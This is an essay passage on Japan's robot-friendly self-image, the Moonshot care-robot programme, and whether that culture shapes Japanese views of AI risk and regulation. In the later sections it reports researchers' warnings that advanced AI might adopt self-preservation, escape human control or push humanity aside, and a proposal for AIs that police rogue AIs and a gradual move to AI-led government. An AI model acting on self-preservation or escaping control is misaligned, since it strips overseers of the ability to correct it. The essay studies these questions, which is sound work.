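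Her evidence about migrant workers is stronger. In 2010 she cited economy ministry survey data in which elderly people preferred their own children as carers, then robots, then foreigners. She argued that many Japanese people, especially the elderly and conservative politicians, preferred humanoids because robots brought no cultural differences or memories of the war. Engineers told Šabanović something similar. One said that bringing in people of other nationalities "makes people nervous", and that this was one reason robots had succeeded in Japan. The robot designer Tomotaka Takahashi compared robots to exchange students who live with a family and must learn its ways.

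Some people who build robots see them as a substitute for immigrants. But in 2019, while Abe was still prime minister, the government introduced a new visa that opened nursing care, farming and several other fields to more foreign workers.

### How engineers and companies made a tradition

The historian Eric Hobsbawm used the term "invented tradition" for something fairly new that people present as ancient. Šabanović applies it to the *karakuri* dolls of the Edo period (1600–1867), clockwork figures that could, for example, carry tea to a guest. Exhibitors and engineers often present them as the ancestors of Japanese robots. In the 1930s, though, popular pictures of robots showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. Drawing on the historian Kenji Ito, Šabanović writes that the dolls had become fairly obscure by the time they resurfaced in the 1960s, as an answer to the charge that Japan's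 technology depended on foreign inventions. The dolls were an awkward answer because, as Brødsgaard points out, their makers had used Dutch clockwork technology.

By 2005 the dolls were an established part of the story. The organisers of that year's World Expo in Aichi, which had over 22 million visitors, displayed them at the entrance to the Robot Pavilion. The dolls are genuine, and people in the Edo period enjoyed them, but the line of descent from a tea-carrying doll to a humanoid is invented.

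Kovacic describes how companies and the government have given robots a national family tree of this kind. They rely heavily on the word *monozukuri*, "making things", which suggests old habits of craftsmanship. The University of Tokyo's *Japan, the World's Leading "Robot Nation"* calls robotics the driving force behind Japan's *monozukuri* culture, but says the word has been used for Japanese manufacturing only since the end of the twentieth century. Toshiba boasts of 140 unbroken years of "monozukuri DNA". The family tree also includes fiction. An engineer known as the father of Honda's humanoid ASIMO recalled that the first thing the company told him was "Make Atom!", Atom being Astro Boy's Japanese name.

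Šabanović saw the same process among researchers. She spent four months at AIST in 2005, visited sixteen other laboratories and interviewed 25 researchers. In 2012 Shibata showed her around Nanto, the city where workers assemble the robot seal Paro. He took her to woodcarvers and a paper studio and compared making the seal to these local crafts. Workers trim each seal's fur by hand, but automated machines make its circuits and companies around the world supply parts. The story of its birth in Nanto also leaves out Shibata's work on it in Tsukuba, at MIT and in Zurich.

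Her account of HRP-2, a humanoid that performed a folk dance, shows how practical engineers could be about tradition. The researchers and their industrial partners had spent six years looking for a commercial use for the robot and failed. Dancing was a convenient way to develop the hardware and software, although the movements were so fast that they damaged the machine. The researchers also considered shaping the robot like Astro Boy. They worried that people would object to putting a boy to work, but the main problem was that his slim, round body left too little room for the parts. They chose a design by an artist who had worked on *Patlabor*, an animated series in which robots do construction and other municipal jobs.

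Šabanović thinks that culture and technology shape each other, and she credits Japanese roboticists with discussing values that scientists elsewhere tend to leave unspoken. She does not accuse them of cynicism, but she objects that they assume a single, uniform Japanese culture and rarely test that assumption on users. Her method could have exaggerated the pattern, since she interviewed people in English and they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States. She replies that her interviewees usually raised the subject of culture themselves and also wrote about it in their publications.

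### From Innovation 25 to Moonshot

Robertson's book came out more than two years before the government adopted the Moonshot goals. Her 2018 essay covered Abe's plans as far as Society 5.0, and her 2022 chapter on robots and kinship cited government pages on Innovation 25 and Society 5.0, but none on Moonshot. Other scholars have extended the critique to Moonshot.

Brødsgaard makes the connection most directly. She studied the Miraikan, a national science museum in Tokyo, through its website and two visits in 2023. She describes the museum's robots as part of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future achieved through science and technology. Visitors see the robots in a museum run by JST, the agency that manages Goal 3 and is one of the robots' funders.

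The museum had earlier displayed roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's lifelike androids to prompt visitors to think about what a human being is. By late 2023 it had replaced them with cuter companion robots. Children could watch the robot dog aibo and hold up signs asking Keparan, a furry blue robot, to wink or wave. They then carried a tablet through a model town of the future and explored questions such as what it would be like to have a robot become their friend. Brødsgaard argues that the exhibits make life with robots seem inevitable and justify it with the story of Japan's love of robots.

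She did not study how visitors responded, but she cites earlier visitors who saw robots mainly as convenient tools, which suggests that the message does not always reach visitors. Her evidence on Moonshot is even thinner. In her conclusion about policy, she writes that the essence of Japan's robot strategy has changed little since Innovation 25, whose main focus she describes as robots that would lighten women's workload, raise the birth rate and take over undesirable jobs. She says in half a sentence, without quotation, that Working Group 3's report on Goal 3 echoes many of the same sentiments. The group did want robots for dangerous work and places short of labour, which fits the aim about undesirable jobs, but she offers nothing from the report to show that it also aimed to lighten women's workload or raise the birth rate.

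Goal 1 offers a better parallel. Its avatars are meant to let people work while they raise children or care for relatives, much as the telecommuting wife Robertson describes could keep her career without leaving home. In both cases, technology fits paid work around family care, which the family still provides. But Goal 1 does not assign that care to women. The robot of Goal 3 is also an odd fit for a traditional household. The working group called it a member of the family, but it accompanies one person from birth to death, and the project that grew out of the idea promises a robot for each person. It would suit someone who lives alone at least as well as the Inobes.

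Giulia De Togni, an anthropologist at the University of Edinburgh, spent 14 months in robotics laboratories in Japan and Britain in 2022 and 2023. She interviewed 30 engineers in each country, along with 20 potential users, and Moonshot researchers invited her to contribute to a couple of their projects. At a conference in Japan, she watched a prominent roboticist tell thousands of engineers that AI robots would soon transform society, quoting John F. Kennedy's promise to go to the Moon.

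The mood in the laboratories was less triumphant. In one, researchers were developing a large humanoid to cook and fold clothes, under the Goal 3 project's slogan of one robot per person. They let De Togni control its arm through sensors on her own arm. They told her to move slowly so that the robot would not break, and to stay at least two metres away so that it would not hurt her. Then they went into another room and watched through a window. When she made the robot wave at them, they burst out laughing.

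Engineers also prepared the surroundings by removing carpets, adjusting the lighting and installing extra sensors, and in some demonstrations a person secretly controlled much of what the robot did. Robertson had made a similar complaint about publicity films. She says their makers typically speed up the footage considerably, sometimes to between ten and thirty times the original speed. Most of the engineers De Togni interviewed did not expect to see safe, reliable care robots in their lifetimes.

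The people who would use the robots were largely absent from their design. De Togni found almost no workshops in Japan where users could help with design, and some researchers asked her what such a workshop was. The head of one Japanese laboratory started from users' needs and criticised colleagues for expecting people to adapt to a finished machine. But younger researchers had punishing schedules and no incentive to consult the public. When a British engineer giving a talk in Japan urged scientists to be open about failures, a professor in the audience asked how they could then keep up the hype.

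This is good evidence that Moonshot researchers were promising more than they could deliver, as the planners of 2007 had done. It is much weaker evidence that they shared the older plan's ideas about the family. De Togni also saw staged demonstrations and pressure to attract funding in Britain, which had no equivalent of the Inobe family. She overstates the scale of the effort by treating Moonshot's 100 billion yen as an investment in care robots, because that sum covered six goals, including food supply and quantum computing. She finished her fieldwork before companies began putting generative AI into humanoids on a large scale, so the engineers' forecasts may already be out of date.

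That change has also made the programme look less like Innovation 25. The council rewrote Goal 3's targets in 2025 in response to American and Chinese companies. *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month*, from IEEE RAS, the international engineers' society for robotics, describes Japan as "playing catch-up". A government trying to catch up with foreign competitors has reasons to build humanoids regardless of its views on marriage.

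### Replies to the critics

Gray accepts much of this work, though her interviews at Waseda University supported a more sympathetic view. Following Katsuno and White, she objects that critics treat engineers' beliefs only as discourse to deconstruct, when those beliefs might also be ideas worth considering.

Šabanović's own research gives this reply some support. At Waseda she met engineers working on *kansei* robotics, which aims to give machines feeling and a subjective view of the world. They said a robot should avoid an obstacle because of what the obstacle means to it, given its past experience. One robot could learn to respond to the person who regularly maintained it and ignore a stranger. When the engineers built a robot violinist, they could not capture expressive playing by measuring a human player's movements, so they added listeners' comments to the data. Their beliefs about the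 heart changed what they built, which suggests the beliefs were more than publicity. But the engineers also presented their approach as distinctively Japanese without mentioning Kismet, an American robot that used emotional drives to guide its behaviour.

Robertson's earlier writing is a more awkward problem for the critics. In her 2010 article she named Shinto as the main cultural reason Japanese people see robots as benign, and called robots "living things within the Shinto universe". She presented the *karakuri* dolls as part of a long history of public interest in automatons, which is close to the lineage that Šabanović calls invented. She also repeated a forecast that every Japanese household would probably own a robot by 2016. By 2018 she was warning against hype and the stereotype that Japanese people prefer robots to human company. She told White that engineers' religious outlooks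 did not seem to affect how they worked together, but Borthwick still found generalisations about Shinto and Buddhism in the book's last chapter.

Her political argument can stand without the religious one. Both could also be true, because a government can exploit an attitude that people really have. A story that officials and companies repeat for decades may also change how people feel, even if its history is wrong, so showing who built the story doesn't show that nobody came to believe it.

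The shortage of workers is real, and Robertson does not deny it. She objects that politicians turned to machines before they had dealt with discrimination against women, scarce childcare and very long working hours. But she also cites an estimate that Japan would have needed more than 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its labour force at its 1995 level, which suggests how hard the alternatives to robots would be. Even a government with no nostalgia for the *ie* would want to know what robots could do.

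So far, robots have helped in small ways. At a nursing home in Nanto that had used Paro, a robot seal, for more than nine years, staff told Šabanović that they had too few people to give residents individual care. They used Paro to entertain residents who were too weak to exercise and to keep those with cognitive impairments from wandering off. At a care home that used Pepper, a talking humanoid, Wright found that staff still had to help operate the robot, according to Anthropology News.

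## Whether attitudes to robots shape how Japan treats AI risk

If Japanese people are at ease with robots, whether because of old beliefs or years of promotion, they might also be calmer about the dangers of AI. Several writers use this idea to explain why Japan relied for so long on guidelines rather than binding rules. But being calm about AI risk can mean that the public worries little, that researchers take little interest in loss-of-control risk (the risk that advanced AI systems act against human interests and people cannot correct them), or that the government chooses not to regulate. Any of these can be true without the others, and feelings about robots may affect one and not the rest.

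### What the public worries about

In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the American think tank CSIS, Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University argues that public attitudes to AI are the main reason Japan chose soft law, meaning guidelines without penalties. Ichikawa writes that Japanese people are much less afraid than Westerners that today's AI will develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI) and threaten humanity's survival, partly because of religion and popular culture. Ichikawa distinguishes this fear from "real social risks", such as unsafe products and human rights violations, which can come with any new technology.

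Surveys show that many Japanese people are uneasy about AI. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) draws on interviews by the polling company Ipsos with over 23,000 adults in 32 countries, about 1,000 of them in Japan. Japanese respondents were about as pessimistic about AI as people in several Western countries and much more pessimistic than people elsewhere in Asia, whereas Working Group 3 had grouped Japan with the rest of Asia on humanoids. The Japanese had been even more pessimistic about AI in 2022. In a 2023 Kyodo News poll, nearly 70% of Japanese respondents wanted regulation of AI development.

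This counts heavily against any claim that Japanese people welcome AI of every kind, but it doesn't settle Ichikawa's narrower point. The foundation describes worries about jobs, personal data, copyright and unreliable answers, and a person could have all of them without having thought about AGI. Someone could also be fond of a small robot at home and distrust a chatbot run by a large foreign company.

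In Japan, warmth towards AI seems to coexist with worry about it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Report on the Specific Influence on AI Safety* (2025) cites a 2025 survey by the advertising company Dentsu, in which about 65% of 1,000 people in Japan felt able to share their emotions with AI. Among teenagers, 41.9% talked with it at least once a week. The institute mentions these figures as a sign that users may become dependent. It gives no figures for other countries, so the survey does not show that Japanese people are unusually affectionate towards AI.

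The foundation suggests that the pessimism arises because people expect little from the economy, distrust the government and companies that promote AI, and seldom use AI themselves. In OECD data, about 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30–55% in the other countries with comparable figures. The foundation admits that low use could be a result of the pessimism as well as a cause. It does not attribute the pessimism to religion or popular culture, and it mentions robots as a kind of automation that people fear could replace workers. In *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does* (2026), the Tokyo journalist Jay Allen objects to the search for deep explanations, pointing out that AI is popular in the United States too, yet nobody attributes this to the Puritans.

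### Researchers and loss of control

Hiroshi Yamakawa, co-founder of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation for brain-inspired AI, listed eight reasons why Japan tends to be passive about existential risk from AI, such as human extinction. Only one concerns feelings about machines. He thinks polytheistic beliefs and friendly anime encourage people to see AI as a partner and underestimate the danger.

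His other cultural reasons have nothing to do with robots. People practise *sontaku*, guessing what their superiors want and not contradicting it. They prefer discussing specific situations to abstract ones. Japan's "agile governance", a policy of flexible rules that officials keep updating, tends to delay action on distant dangers. The remaining four reasons could apply in many countries. People may not realise how quickly AI is improving, or may find the danger too large to seem real. Most of the debate is in English, and other countries expect little from Japan. Yamakawa offers these as suggestions, without data or ranking, so his list doesn't show how much the friendly anime matters.

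Foreign visitors put more weight on culture. In March 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture and the Japanese company Araya held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people want. Of the 65 participants, 27 were from Japan, 21 were from the West and 17 joined online. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* says that Japanese participants had strong intuitions that AI would live in harmony with people. It suggests that Buddhist and Shinto ideas lead to the conclusion that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be conscious and "aligned by default". A senior researcher from RIKEN, a national research institute, said that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible, but that "living alongside one seems possible".

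The RIKEN researcher accepted that humans might lose control of AI, a premise that frightens many Western safety researchers, but drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. Unfamiliarity with the subject may also explain much of the reaction the organisers met. They report that the word "alignment" translates poorly into Japanese and that their introduction was too quick and technical. Afterwards, most survey respondents expressed urgency and concern about alignment. A religious outlook would be unlikely to change in two days, although people who attend such a conference are presumably more willing than most to take the subject seriously.

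Yamakawa has since called for research on how people could survive and live well if they cannot control superintelligence as they wish, in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (June 2024). In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), he hypothesized that advanced AI might, under certain conditions, come to hold benevolent values. He warned that it could also adopt goals such as self-preservation and escape human control.

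He took the idea to the public in June 2025 with *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*. It argues that Western methods of controlling AI may fail as AI becomes more capable, and calls for humans and AIs to "live in symbiosis". It presents this as an offer from Japan, which has a tradition of welcoming robots as companions. At a meeting in Tokyo the next month, Yamakawa set out what symbiosis would require:

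- AI systems that develop ethics favourable to humans
- other AI systems that watch for rogue ones and restrain them
- a treaty of mutual defence between humans and AIs
- human organisations that AIs trust, to manage a gradual move from human-led to AI-led government

According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he warned there of "betrayal", in which an AI pushes humanity aside to protect itself. When asked what humans could offer AIs in return, he said AIs might learn from the robustness that living things have built up over a very long time. Hitoshi Matsubara, a veteran AI researcher, said he had agreed to sign the manifesto almost by reflex, and traced this to reading *Astro Boy* as a child. Participants also compared a safe future to Shinto's "eight million gods", with many AIs of differing values and no single one in charge.

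These researchers are as worried about losing control as many of their Western colleagues, but by their own account the robot stories do seem to have influenced the remedy they propose. It is unclear whether that remedy would work. One reader replied online that living as equals with a superintelligence would require solving the alignment problem first, while another defended the plan as preparation for a future in which control partly fails. The idea also appeals to some people outside Japan, including Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, who was among the first signatories. The organisers admit that support has been slow to grow.

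Others in Japan do more conventional safety work. At a forum in June 2024, Koichi Takahashi introduced the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese group for this kind of research. A technical safety conference in Tokyo that year attracted 26 people who were new to the field, according to *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*.

### What Goal 3's planners thought could go wrong

Working Group 3 had good reason to think about control, since it wanted robots that repair and improve themselves and act without human commands. The Moonshot International Symposium report discusses danger in a few short passages.

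The group warned that a robot that learns in a bad environment will learn strange things, and that a hacker could steal its information or hijack it. Such a robot might become "antisocial". As a defence, the group proposed tamper resistance, or making software, hardware and stored data hard for an outsider to analyse. It also wanted robots to stop safely when parts break or malfunction, with two or three layers of protection at every level from the whole service down to the materials.

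In all these cases the trouble starts with an intruder, bad data or a broken part. The group did not consider a robot that works as its makers intended, learns from good data and still does something people don't want. It also did not ask how anyone would correct a robot that resisted correction. The items under the report's heading "AI control" are about planning a robot's movements in a changing environment. Tamper resistance could make loss of control harder to detect if it kept out inspectors as well as hackers. The group listed "AI with ethics like human" among its aims for 2050, but did not say whose ethics or how engineers would test them.

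The group's doubts about AI progress might explain the omission. Cultural ease with robots might too, but the report gives less direct evidence for it. The group expected that progress towards AI that learns and evolves by itself, as humans do, would "soon stall", and this was one of its arguments for developing AI and robots together. People who expect AI to stall have little reason to plan for superintelligence. The discussion of safety does not draw on the remark about distaste for humanoids.

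The group discussed ethics under the usual heading of ELSI, the ethical, legal and social implications of research. It took much of this discussion from the government's existing AI principles, including a call for an "AI-Ready Society", in which people redesign society so that they can use AI effectively and safely. This leaves much of the adjustment to society.

### Why Japan chose guidelines

James Wright, the anthropologist who studied Pepper in a care home, investigated where these principles came from. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), he traced official policy from 2014 to 2023 through documents and interviews with three experts who helped write the main texts.

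The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence set up an ethics committee after a public outcry over sexism, caused by a journal cover that showed a humanoid maid holding a broom. The committee's 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism, but they did say that AI itself should follow them if it was to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The Society's announcement referred to Astro Boy. The story of humans and robots living together clearly influenced these guidelines, but the government's later principles dropped the idea that AI itself should obey them, even though several of the same experts worked on both.

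Officials considered the problem of control. The communications ministry's 2017 draft guidelines named controllability as one of nine principles. One of Wright's interviewees recalled that computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars insisted that humans must control it. The drafters chose an "abstract and soft law approach" that both sides could accept. On this account, Japan adopted soft law partly because its experts disagreed about loss of control, which is nearly the opposite of Ichikawa's explanation that the Japanese were not anxious about it. But this is only one person's memory, and the drafters also wanted to avoid holding back research.

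Wright's three interviewees disagreed about whether the principles were Japanese. One said they contained no specifically Japanese values. The drafters had considered a ban on military AI, in keeping with the constitution's renunciation of war, but dropped it to make international agreement easier. Another thought the ministry's phrase "AI network society" reflected a Japanese view of humans and AI as interdependent. The third said the ministry had invented the phrase to win control of AI policy from two rival ministries, since networks were its responsibility.

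Wright is most critical of ELSI, which in his view lets engineers decide what to build and leaves ethicists to make the result acceptable. He thinks the government's visions of future technology distract from present harms such as discrimination. For example, he notes that all nine Moonshot programme managers were Japanese men, although official AI principles promise diversity. Safety researchers, by contrast, want more attention to future AI. Both complaints would make sense if the planners pictured future AI mainly as a helper and so gave little thought to present or future harms.

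The bioethicists Jecker and Nakazawa see more of a cultural divide in such principles. *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics* (2022) starts from a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, most of which include transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They regard these as cautious, Western values and suggest the hopeful Moonshot goals as a corrective. But Japan's own guidelines of 2017 to 2019 list almost the same values. According to Wright's interviewees, the drafters compiled these guidelines largely from international texts.

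Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who wrote some of the economy ministry's white papers on agile governance, also gives culture a role. In *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), a CSIS interview, he says Japan promotes AI because it has a shortage of workers and a "robot-friendly culture", perhaps with roots in animism. He gives other reasons for Japan's lack of a strict AI law. He says that AI mostly amplifies risks that existing laws on cars, medicine or finance already cover, and that legislators cannot keep up with the technology. He adds that Japanese companies follow official guidance so readily that a government panel feared new rules would scare them away from AI altogether. This last reason is also cultural, but it concerns how companies respond to officials.

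### From guidelines towards penalties

Japan nearly changed course in 2024, when the ruling party and the Cabinet Office both recommended rules for the most powerful models. Ichikawa thinks the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws. By February 2025 a government panel had backed away from such rules. Habuka attributes this to the difficulty of assessing advanced models, the United States turning away from regulation under Donald Trump, and an election that left the government without a majority. Japanese attitudes to robots are very unlikely to have changed twice in a year, so they probably do not explain these shifts.

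The AI law that the Diet passed on 28 May 2025 is mainly meant to promote AI. It lets the government investigate and advise companies, but it has no penalties. The AI Safety Institute, which Japan announced soon after Britain and the United States set up theirs, is not a regulator either. Habuka calls it an organisation for promoting AI, on the theory that companies will use AI more if they believe it is safe. The institute's 2025 report covers twelve topics, from overreliance on chatbots to cyberattacks and the environment, but not loss of control. This is weak evidence of indifference to that risk, because the report focused on effects on society, and about 70% of the initial examples came from the news.

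Cyberattacks changed the government's mind. In June 2026 it published a draft revision of its AI plan, only six months after adopting the original. It had in mind powerful models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. On 18 November a Cabinet Office working group outlined a stricter law, as the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). Providers of high-performance AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could demand information and issue orders, and the safety institute would have a larger role. The group compared foreign rules:

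| | Models covered | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (outline) | Models able to play a central part in serious harm, if people in Japan use them to some extent; no numerical threshold yet | For failing to report or obey an order; amount undecided |
| European Union | General-purpose models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros |
| California and some other US states | Foundation models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train | Up to 1 million dollars |

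The Japanese outline covers AI that people misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and seriously disrupts society. The second category could include loss of control, but it could equally mean an ordinary fault in a widely used system. The working group still says it would be wrong to regulate AI development itself. It is also reluctant to put the same duties on companies that build another firm's AI into their products, so the maker of a household robot might escape most of those duties.

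The working group also recorded that some companies had refused to cooperate with a government investigation under the existing law. Soft law depends on the readiness to comply that Habuka described, which at least some AI providers lacked. On 27 November a government panel outlined the draft bill, which includes penalties, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

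The government is still promoting AI. It plans to declare that Japan should be the leading AI nation after the United States and China, and to invest heavily in AI for machines and vehicles, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). It cites national security and a wish to depend less on other countries. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* describes a separate effort to remove rules that hinder AI. At a summit in France in November, Prime Minister Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety but did not sign the final document, according to Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026).

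### A comparison with the United States

The United States has no official story about living with robots, and Jecker and Nakazawa list many frightening American ones, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Yet Habuka describes the American approach to regulation as led by the market, and Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day he took office, which suggests that such stories do not lead to strict laws. Britain hosted the 2023 summit on AI safety, where governments discussed catastrophic risks, but Ichikawa counts it among the countries that have since moved towards deregulation. Both countries also refused to sign the statement at the Paris AI summit in 2025, so Takaichi's decision in France was not peculiar to Japan.

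A government can therefore choose light regulation whether its people grew up with friendly robots like Astro Boy or hostile ones like the Terminator. Japan and the United States both want to compete, and this explains their policies better than culture does. Culture may still explain some of the difference between the two countries' researchers, since the idea that humans should live with an AI they cannot control has had prominent supporters in Japan. But the United States also has most of the leading AI companies, and its researchers argue about loss of control in their own language. They would probably have paid more attention to it than Japanese researchers did even if both had grown up with the same fictional robots.
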